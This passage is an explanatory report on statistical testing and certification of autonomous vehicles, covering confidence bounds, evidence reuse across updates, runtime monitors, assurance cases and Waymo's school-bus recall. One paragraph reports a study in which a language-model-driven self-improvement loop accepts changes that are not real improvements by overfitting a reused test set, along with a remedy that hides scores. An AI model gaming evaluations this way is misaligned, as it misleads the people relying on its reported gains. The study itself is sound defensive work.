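To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this probability to 0.05 and solve for p. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

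np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, the team can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the failure rate is below 1 percent also depends on what the team knew before the test, so it may not be 95 percent. If one run fails, the team needs about 473 runs in total to support the same claim.

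The bound depends on the runs being independent. If the 300 runs are ten repeats of 30 scenes, and the vehicle always behaves the same way in a given scene, the team has in effect done 30 tests and can only claim a failure rate below about 10 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem for cases such as a nuclear reactor's protection system. When its calculation allows for correlation, a long enough record without failures supports less confidence than the same record from independent tests.

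For rare accidents, the required number of tests becomes enormous. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the calculation to driverless cars. American drivers had caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car's rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

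without a single death. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, this would take about 12.5 years.

Other claims require more or less driving. To show that the cars cause 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. But 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test driving alone. They called for other kinds of tests, pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

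A bigger fleet shortens the wait but does not solve the problem of changing software. With 3,000 cars, the 275 million miles would take about five months. If the company updates its software every week, those miles cover some 22 versions. The probability of no deaths is then

(1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × …,

with one term for each version, where n₁ is the number of miles driven by the first version and p₁ its rate of deaths per mile. The clean record limits the average rate over all the miles, but not the rate of the newest version. That version has driven only 12.6 million miles, which on their own are compatible with up to 24 deaths per 100 million miles, or 22 times the human rate.

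In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) makes the same objection to calculations like this one and extends it to changes in the surroundings. Koopman adds that the human rate is hard to determine and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one. For example, they might compare their vehicles' record on easy roads with a human average that includes dangerous roads.

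### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Restarting the count after every update is often too strict. A new version that differs only in how it displays the battery level should not need another 275 million miles of driving. But it is difficult to justify how much of the old evidence still applies.

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with earlier knowledge. The assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the results. When tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone could justify an exact prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor therefore states only a limited belief and calculates the result for the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

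Zhao and colleagues use the same human death rate in an example where an assessor is 90 percent confident, before any road test, that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The assessor might believe this because a simple, separately verified safety system backs up the car's learned software. In the least favourable case, the car has a 90 percent chance of being exactly 100 times safer and a 10 percent chance of being only just worse than a human. The worse car would drive 69 million miles without a death 47 percent of the time, and the better one 99 percent of the time. After that many miles without a death, the assessor's doubt falls from 10 percent to about 5, which gives the required 95 percent confidence with a quarter of the mileage.

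The reduction in required miles comes from the earlier evidence, so a weak prior can make the requirement stricter. If the assessor starts with only 10 percent confidence in the car, the method requires 476 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues extend the calculation to an update. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has some confidence that the new one is no worse. The number of further miles needed depends heavily on that confidence:

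| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 99 percent | About 19 million |
| 80 percent | About 170 million |

At 80 percent, the new version needs more miles than the old one did because the assessor had a strong direct reason to trust the old version, such as its safety system, but has only a comparison to support the new one. If the safety system is unchanged and the assessor has the same 90 percent direct confidence in the new version, 69 million miles are enough to assess it from scratch.

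If the assessor has any doubt that the new version is at least as good as the old one, more miles on the old version help only up to a point. An extremely long clean record may mean that the old version was almost perfect, which is weak evidence about a new version that might be worse. Beyond that point, the conservative calculation requires more testing of the new version.

The method can also reuse evidence in new surroundings. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there, unchanged, in summer. Difficult situations make up 14 percent of the winter scenarios and 9 percent of the summer ones, so they assume 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They also assume 80 percent confidence, for each season, that the vehicle fails in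 at most one scenario in 10,000. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure support the claim that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000 about as strongly as 120 summer scenarios without a failure.

With 200 summer scenarios already completed, those 1,000 winter scenarios raise the confidence from 84.4 to 89.9 percent, and further winter driving adds little. This limit comes from the assessor's initial beliefs, so more data cannot remove it. The 90 percent figure is also partly a matter of judgement, because summer has less rain and darkness but may have more cyclists and children in the street. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes, which are harder to compare, to future work.

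The calculation is sound if the beliefs behind it are sound, but engineers must justify those beliefs separately. They could justify 99 percent confidence for the cargo vehicle's battery display by showing that the display program can't affect driving. This would be very hard for a retrained planner, especially if the regression tests had revealed even a few new failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an unchanged safety system could keep the accident rate roughly constant while the learned software changes, but they note that the new software may make different mistakes, some of which the safety system might handle less well.

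### Passing by trying again

Repeated testing also gives a bad system more chances to pass. Suppose the cargo vehicle fails 10 percent of its runs, and the team will release it if it completes 20 runs without a failure. It will pass with probability

0.9²⁰ = 0.12.

If it fails, the engineers make a small change and try again. Suppose the changes have no effect. The chance of passing at least one of five attempts is

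1 − (1 − 0.12)⁵ = 0.48.

A pass on the fifth attempt would look like proof that the fourth change had worked, even though the vehicle is no better than before. A team that keeps driving until it has 20 successes in a row will eventually get them, after about 72 runs on average.

The simplest remedy is to report every attempt and limit the number of attempts in advance. Suppose a team wants at most a 5 percent chance of releasing a vehicle that fails one run in ten. If the team allows only one attempt, the vehicle must complete 29 runs without a failure. If it allows five, it can limit the chance of a wrong pass to 1 percent per attempt, which requires 44 runs without a failure each time.

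Engineers also want to look at results as they arrive, because nobody wants to finish a long trial of a vehicle that is obviously failing. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows this. The team chooses an acceptable failure rate, for example 2 percent, and an unacceptable one, for example 10 percent. After each run, it updates a score that compares how well the two rates explain the results:

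- A success adds ln(0.98/0.90) = 0.085.
- A failure subtracts ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61.
- The team accepts the vehicle when the score reaches 2.94 and rejects it when the score falls to −2.94.

The limits are the logarithms of 19 and 1/19, which correspond to error rates of about 5 percent. A vehicle that never fails passes after 35 runs. One failure lengthens the test to 55 runs, and a vehicle that fails twice in the first five is rejected. The chance of accepting a vehicle with a 10 percent failure rate stays at about 5 percent no matter how often the team checks the score, but only within a single test of a fixed version. If the engineers change the vehicle during the test, they have to start again, and the limit on attempts still applies.

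### Developing for the test

Developers who reuse the same test scenarios can fit the system to them. If an autonomous vehicle fails at a particular crossing, they adjust it and run the same crossing again. After enough rounds, the vehicle may handle every scenario in the test set and still do badly at other crossings. This can happen even if the developers never put the test scenarios into the training data, because each result influences the next design.

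In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a self-improving program accepts changes that are not real improvements. A language model proposed up to eight changes at a time to a classifier that predicts forest types. Over 200 rounds, the program reused one fixed test set to decide which changes to keep, and the researchers used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check whether the changes were real improvements. With some of the usual selection methods, up to 20.7 percent of the accepted changes were not real improvements.

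Their remedy, REUSE, keeps the test set separate from everything used in development and hides the scores. The developers learn only which change, if any, the evaluators accepted. Since this is all they learn, the evaluators can count every sequence of decisions that might have shaped the next proposal and allow for all of them. They start with a total error budget α, such as 5 percent, and give each comparison a share of

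α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where t is the number of the round, p the number of changes accepted so far and K the number of candidates per round. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways in which p acceptances can fall among the earlier rounds.

If the cargo vehicle's team submits one candidate per round (K = 1), the share is 1.25 percent in the first round and, after five acceptances, less than one in ten million in the tenth. If two versions give different results in 5 percent of scenarios, the smallest improvement that a reserved set of 2,000 scenarios can reliably detect rises from about 1.6 percentage points in the first round to 2.9 in the tenth. Because the set becomes less useful with each round, the team will eventually need fresh scenarios.

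In the experiment, REUSE accepted no false improvements, and the final classifiers came within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. This is good evidence for the method on a simple task. But a system that improves on average can still have negative flips, and a vehicle may still be far from safe. The method also treats all scenarios as random draws from the same conditions of use, so it does not cover a move to new roads.

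Hiding the scores also conflicts with engineers' need to study failures. If the vehicle hits a child in a reserved scenario, the evaluators should give the developers the recording, move the scenario to the developers' regression suite and replace it with a new one drawn at random. This uses up a little of the reserve each time, so the team should do most of its diagnosis on a separate set that developers may use freely.

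### Rare failures

Even a team that avoids all these traps may improve its system very slowly. Suppose the cargo vehicle has 1,000 kinds of failure, each occurring once in a million hours. Together they cause one failure every 1,000 hours. In 10,000 hours of testing, the team can expect about ten failures, most likely all of different kinds. If the engineers fix all ten perfectly, they remove 1 percent of the risk, and the average interval between failures grows from 1,000 hours to 1,010.

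Koopman's "heavy tail" argument concerns the many rare events that are individually negligible but collectively dangerous. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Koopman compared two driverless cars that each encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its engineers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing reveals only 1 percent of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of the argument, Koopman concluded that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make such a car acceptably safe.

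The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on how many kinds of failure a real vehicle has and how much each repair achieves. In the 2018 talk, Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail". Each repair removes more risk if it covers a whole class of failures, such as all those caused by hidden markings. If each of the ten repairs also prevents nine other kinds of failure, the team removes 10 percent of the risk instead of 1 percent, and later repairs should help in the same way.

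Repairs can also achieve less than expected. In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a *Wired* report about a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. Koopman also points out that a rare situation may consist of ordinary things in an unusual combination, such as a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Because nobody can train a vehicle for every such combination, Koopman wants vehicles to recognise when they can't handle a situation and get help from a person. Safety then depends on how much risk remains from situations that nobody has seen.

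### Estimating unseen failures

The results of a test contain some information about the failures it missed. If most kinds of failure have occurred several times, few others are likely to remain. If nearly every failure is new, many more are probably waiting. I. J. Good published an estimate based on this idea in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The combined rate of all the unseen kinds is approximately

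f₁/T,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and T is the total test time.

Compare the vehicle with 1,000 rare kinds of failure to one with ten kinds that each occur once in 10,000 hours. Both fail once per 1,000 hours, and both should have about 50 failures in a test of 50,000 hours:

| Expected result after 50,000 hours | Ten common kinds | 1,000 rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen at least once | Almost all 10 | 49 |
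| Kinds seen exactly once | 0.3 | 48 |
| Estimated rate of unseen failures | One in about 150,000 hours | One in about 1,050 hours |

The two vehicles have the same overall failure rate, but the estimate shows that repairs will greatly improve one and barely improve the other. For the latter, the team learns early that it should focus less on individual repairs and more on general safeguards, such as lower speeds or a monitor that stops the vehicle when its sensors disagree.

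The calculation requires the team to leave the vehicle unchanged during the test. If engineers repair each fault at once, it can't recur, so every kind will appear to be rare. They can instead track how often new kinds of failure appear. The Department of Defense's reliability handbook recommends a measure of this type, the expected rate of failures from faults that the team would correct but has not yet seen. It advises managers to bring the rate close to zero before delivery. But the rate may not stay low after retraining.

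The estimate also depends on how engineers define a kind of failure. They might record ten collisions with half-hidden pedestrians as one kind seen ten times, which adds nothing to f₁, or as ten kinds seen once each, which adds ten. They should fix the categories before the test and check whether another reasonable choice changes the conclusion. If no kind has occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, but the real rate may not be. A test of 50,000 hours can't rule out an unseen danger that occurs once in 100,000 hours.

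Directed search can help with rare failures if engineers already have a model that produces them. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes using a fast surrogate model to find dangerous conditions, then estimating how often they lead to failure with importance sampling, the reweighting described earlier. This can measure a one-in-a-million combination of speed, distance and braking with far fewer runs than random testing.

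## From accumulated evidence to approval and use

An official eventually has to decide whether the results of these cycles justify putting the system into use. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations, which makes it more a legal judgement than a scientific one. The paper adds that most existing standards contain little about autonomy or uncertainty. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, points out that acceptance tests cannot cover every decision an autonomous system might face. Officials therefore need some reason beyond passed tests to expect good behaviour in situations nobody has tested.

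### An assurance case for the cargo vehicle

An assurance case sets out that reason so that other people can examine and challenge it. In the method the Department of Defense recommends, developers begin with a claim about the whole system and divide it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with test results, analysis or design documents. They also write down the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and any defeaters, which are objections that would make a claim false or leave it unsupported.

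For the driverless cargo vehicle, the top claim might be that software version 12 can supply the remote camp at night, at up to 50 kilometres an hour, without unreasonable danger to people on the route. The official would be approving only that version, for that task, under those conditions and up to that speed.

| Subclaim | Main evidence | After engineers retrain the detection program |
|---|---|---|
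| The vehicle detects people and obstacles at least 40 metres away at night | Reserved test scenes, a simulated batch, night trials | Reopen fully, because the results describe the old network |
| It stops within 40 metres of detecting them | Skid tests, brake tests, measured computing delay | Measure the delay again, but keep the skid and brake tests |
| It stops if dust or fog cuts visibility below 40 metres | Tests of a separate visibility sensor | Keep, after checking that the sensor's signal still reaches the planner |
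| A separate monitor brakes if the main software fails to | Tests with deliberately inserted faults | Keep the tests of its logic, but check it against the new network's errors |
| Remote operators answer the vehicle's questions correctly and in time | Trials with operators on night shifts | Reopen if the new network asks more questions or different ones |
| The evidence applies to the installed version | Automatic records from each test | Renew for every release |

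The first two subclaims support the top claim only if they hold at the same time. With a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a delay of half a second, the vehicle needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, which leaves eight metres to spare. But rain makes the road slippery and shortens the distance at which a camera can detect a pedestrian. If the team measured detection on clear nights and braking on a wet afternoon, the vehicle could pass both tests and still hit someone on a rainy night.

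One defeater concerns the road surface. The skid tests took place on a paved track, but the route to the camp is unpaved. If wet mud has a friction of 0.25, the stopping distance grows to about 46 metres and the second subclaim is false. More runs on the same track would not reveal this. The team can measure friction on the route itself and lower the speed limit to 40 kilometres an hour, which shortens the stopping distance to about 31 metres. The top claim then has to change too, and the official approves the vehicle with the lower speed limit.

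After retraining, the team reopens only the parts in the last column. If the new network takes 0.2 seconds longer, then at the lower speed limit the vehicle travels another two metres before braking. It still stops within 40 metres, so the team can record the new delay and close that subclaim without another skid test.

The department warns that assurance cases are expensive to maintain, become intricate, and make overall confidence hard to calculate. If the team is 95 percent confident in each of the six subclaims, its confidence that all six are true is about 74 percent if they are independent, and could be as low as 70 percent if they are not. The department also wants developers to build the case alongside the system, so a team that thinks of the mud early has time to book a skid test on the route.

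### Approval in steps

An official does not have to approve everything at once. Under task-based certification, which the Department of Defense includes among its recommended practices, a system gains approval for particular tasks. For the cargo vehicle, the steps might be as follows:

| Step | What the vehicle may do | What the team must show first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry loads inside the fenced base by day, at 20 kilometres an hour, with a person aboard | The person can always take over in time |
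| 2 | Do the same with nobody aboard | The monitor and the remote link work, and the team can explain every takeover in step 1 |
| 3 | Drive to the camp by day at up to 40 kilometres an hour | Detection and braking are good enough on the real route |
| 4 | Drive to the camp by night | Detection works in the dark, and the vehicle recognises poor visibility |

If the team has misjudged the vehicle, an accident at 20 kilometres an hour inside a fence will probably do less harm than one on the open route. Each step also produces realistic data. After 1,000 trips without a dangerous failure, the team can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 percent of such trips end in one, but this covers only trips of the same kind. A thousand daytime trips test the brakes and the radio well but provide almost no evidence of whether the vehicle can detect a person in dark clothing at night.

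A vehicle approved only for daylight must leave early enough to return before dark. Fog is harder to plan for because it can arrive without warning, so the vehicle needs to be able to stop safely in conditions it isn't approved for.

Tasks that pass their tests separately can conflict. The cargo vehicle might have one approved behaviour for moving out of the way of an ambulance and another for staying still while people cross. Someone has to decide which behaviour has priority when an ambulance comes up behind the vehicle while it is stopped for a child, and then test that combination.

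The department suggests basing the standard for each task on the training and proficiency standards that human operators already have to meet. This gives the official a familiar benchmark, but a human driving test leaves out much that examiners take for granted. An examiner doesn't check whether a candidate can recognise a child in a dinosaur costume as a child, and a machine could pass the same test without that ability.

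Approval should also be reversible. The official can decide in advance which events would return the vehicle to the previous stage, such as one collision or retraining of the detection program. After retraining, a person might ride along for the new version's first hundred trips.

### What a runtime monitor has to prove

With runtime assurance, an onboard monitor can override the autonomous software. The Department of Defense describes this monitor as deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same inputs. For the cargo vehicle, it might be a short program with its own radar that brakes whenever an object ahead is about to come within stopping distance, without needing to identify the object.

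According to the department, a monitor lets testers try riskier behaviour safely, and the data it records can support certification. A validated monitor can also, in some cases, reduce the driving needed to support a safety claim. Suppose a team wants to show with 95 percent confidence that a system makes at most one uncorrected dangerous error in 100,000 hours. Testing the whole system would take about 300,000 hours of driving without such an error. With a monitor, the team can instead show that the main software makes fewer than one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, which takes about 3,000 hours, and that the monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of these errors, which takes 299 dangerous situations without a miss. The overall confidence is somewhat lower, but still at least 90 percent.

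The monitor's 1 percent miss rate has to hold in the situations where the main software goes wrong. If dust on the route blinds the camera and the radar together, both programs fail at once. If this shared cause accounts for 5 percent of the dangerous errors, the monitor misses all of those and 1 percent of the rest, about 6 percent in total, and an uncorrected error occurs about once in 17,000 hours. The 299 test situations therefore have to come from realistic failures of the main software, including those in dust, because easy obstacles on a clean track would make the monitor look better than it is.

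The team has to show several other things about the monitor:

- It acts early enough. From 40 kilometres an hour on wet mud, the vehicle needs about 25 metres for braking alone and another metre if the monitor takes a tenth of a second to react. A radar with a range of 25 metres would be too short.
- It can override the main computer even if that computer has crashed or is sending the opposite command.
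- It brings the vehicle to a state that is actually safe. Stopping is reasonable on an empty road and dangerous on a railway crossing.
- It rarely intervenes without need. If it checks for danger ten times a second and wrongly finds it once in a million checks, the vehicle makes a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours, perhaps with a loaded truck close behind.

The department acknowledges that a monitor makes the system more complex, uses computing power and needs its own verification and validation. It also says that engineers have difficulty defining the boundary of safe behaviour when many factors matter at once, and checking it in real time.

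A monitor can work with any algorithm that meets its interface requirements. This helps iterative development because engineers can change the main software and keep much of the evidence about the monitor. But if the new software drives faster or takes steeper roads, they have to check the monitor's braking distances again.

The monitor protects people only from dangers that somebody has written into its rules. A monitor that checks for imminent collisions will not intervene if the vehicle delivers ammunition to the wrong camp. It may also fail to react when a vehicle slowly passes a stopped school bus, because there is nothing to collide with until a child steps out.

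### Testing after deployment

The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing even after acceptance. It recommends continuous monitoring of systems in use, regular tests in realistic scenarios, and red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a system fail. This requires permanent staff, may disrupt normal operations, and raises questions about data security and privacy.

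A failure in use should start a new redesign cycle. The operator first restricts any operation that could repeat the failure, such as night driving. Engineers then diagnose the fault, correct it and retest the system, as they did during development. They release the correction to a few vehicles before the rest, and compare the failure rate in use with a target they set beforehand.

For this last step, the team needs to count the opportunities for failure as well as the failures. If the cargo vehicle wrongly drove on in 12 of 2,000 encounters with pedestrians, its failure rate was 0.6 percent. An unchanged vehicle would have about a 5 percent chance of completing the next 500 encounters without a failure, so doing so would be fairly good evidence of some improvement. A quiet month with only 40 encounters would show very little. To show that the rate is now below 0.1 percent, the team needs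 about 3,000 encounters without a failure.

The vehicle's own records are also incomplete. If the software never recognises a pedestrian, its log may look like that of an uneventful drive. Roadside cameras and reports from people nearby can reveal such failures because they don't depend on that software.

### What the rules require after a change

Rules for changed systems differ mainly in who has to look at the change before its release.

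| Rule | Where it applies | What developers must do after a change |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | American autonomous weapons | Repeat tests to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded, and test new operating states |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products whose makers choose to follow it | Analyse the effects of the change and update the safety case |
| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle software updates in countries that apply it | Determine whether the update affects an approved system and, if so, return to the approval authority |

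The directive deals with weapons, so it would not cover the unarmed cargo vehicle. Its requirement to test new operating states suits a system that moves between clearly defined states, such as searching and engaging. A retrained network can behave differently without adding a new state, and detecting that change then depends on how good the repeated tests are.

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard, first published in 2020, that Koopman helped to write. It requires a safety case (an assurance case for safety) but sets no pass mark, such as a maximum number of crashes. Developers must also choose indicators that would show during use if an assumption in the case is wrong. For the cargo vehicle, one indicator might be how often a remote operator gives a wrong answer.

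The UN regulation, in force since 2021, is part of a system in which authorities approve each type of vehicle before it is sold. A manufacturer needs an approved process for managing updates and must track which software each vehicle contains. The UN's newer texts on automated driving also call for a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management and reports on vehicles in use. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects afterwards and press for a recall, which for software usually means an update.

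Under all three rules, someone close to the project is usually the first to judge what a change could affect. If that judgement is wrong, the team may skip a test that would have revealed a fault.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, is extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped beside such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Because Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

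Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault as a conflict between two behaviours. The company had designed its vehicles to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. While a vehicle was waiting for a school bus, its software could calculate that the vehicle was in the bus's way and make it drive on. This feature already existed, but the fault appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.

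Anyone assessing that release would have had to realise that a change in prediction could affect a rule about school buses. Waymo's vehicles had passed 100 million miles in July, before the release existed, so those miles could not have revealed such an effect.

In October, Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour while analysing an increase in such incidents. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, so that the software would no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. Waymo said its validation was successful but did not give the results, and installed the correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions, and noted that the vehicles could still detect and avoid people while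 passing a bus. A monitor that checked only for collisions would therefore not have been triggered.

### What happened after the correction

A letter to Waymo from Austin ISD (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November, about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. In one, the vehicle drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The installation continued until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved vehicles with the old software. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials pointed to at least three incidents after the installation finished.

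By mid-January the district's count had risen to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, so the correction had not eliminated the behaviour. It is harder to tell whether the correction had reduced it. At the old rate, about 12 violations would be expected in the eight weeks since the letter, and the chance of five or fewer would be only about 2 percent. But if holidays left only five weeks of school, the expected number falls to 7.5 and the chance of five or fewer rises to about 24 percent. The number of Waymo vehicles on the road at school times may also have changed.

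One of the January incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin was the first to stop for an oncoming school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB is still investigating and has not yet determined the probable cause.

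On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the correction. This doesn't mean that the correction made matters worse, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction, while the period afterwards lasted nearly a year. A fair comparison would require the number of encounters with school buses in each period, but even the total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry could lead to a further recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed.

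Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Several months of school without a citation would be good evidence of progress if the vehicles were still encountering school buses equipped with cameras. It is weaker evidence that the vehicles behave well everywhere, since many violations never lead to a citation, including the first incident that Waymo linked to the fault. Any software changes after November would also have contributed, so the absence of citations since March would not show that the November correction had worked.

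### The company and its critics

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes the update made its vehicles better than human drivers at handling school buses. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company also said that its vehicles had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. That average may be correct even if the vehicles behave poorly around school buses, because such encounters make up a small part of all driving.

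In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that a driverless taxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent human in each specific situation. Koopman compares 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 percent, with a rate of roughly 1 percent among local human drivers. The comparison is crude because a taxi may spend far more time on the road than a private car, and so probably meets more school buses. Violations per encounter would be a better measure for both Waymo's claim and Koopman's. Koopman's other comparison is harder to dismiss. According to the district's police, about 98 percent of drivers cited for passing a school bus did not receive a second citation in the same period, whereas Waymo's vehicles, which share their software, kept receiving them.

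Koopman also thinks Waymo's safety argument no longer holds after the incidents, because two attempted repairs had failed and most of the company's miles came from earlier software. The point about the miles is sound, and Waymo's own explanation supports it. The count of two repairs is doubtful, because the December recall covered the software Waymo had already installed in November. But even one failed repair is a reason to doubt how Waymo validated it.

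Waymo was also criticized for continuing to drive while school buses were running. The district asked it to stop from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but Waymo declined. Koopman wanted Waymo to treat stopped school buses as outside its approved operating conditions until it had proved that a repair worked. Waymo has used such restrictions for other faults. After incidents in construction zones, it limited freeway driving until it could identify the causes (Waymo, 2026). It also tightened weather limits as a temporary remedy for a fault that let vehicles enter flooded roads (NHTSA, 2026). Stopping for eight hours each school day would have cost Waymo much of its business in Austin, but it would have protected children even if Waymo had misdiagnosed the fault.

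### Why passing the tests was not enough

The engineers found that the wrong priority had overridden a software rule, so they changed the rule. The change may have worked exactly as they intended. The software could pass every run of a test that recreated this conflict, but that could still leave other ways of passing a bus untested.

The incidents probably had several causes. Koopman reports that in many of the videos the vehicle did not visibly stop or slow down, which does not fit Waymo's description of vehicles that stopped and then moved off. For the Atlanta incident, NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* relays the company's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway and that its lights and sign were not visible. If so, changing the order of priorities would not have helped, because the vehicle had not detected the signals. In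 the January incident, the software did stop the vehicle and send a query, but a person gave the wrong answer.

In an assurance case, the claim that the vehicle stays stopped for a school bus would need at least three subclaims: that it recognises the bus and its signals, that nothing else overrides the duty to wait, and that remote assistants answer correctly. Waymo's main correction concerned the second, although the same release included other improvements around school buses. Each violation after 17 November was a possible defeater for the whole claim, so Waymo should have reopened all three subclaims. To re-establish them, the company would need tests of each one and a low rate of violations per encounter on the road, with outside cameras to catch violations that its own software misses.
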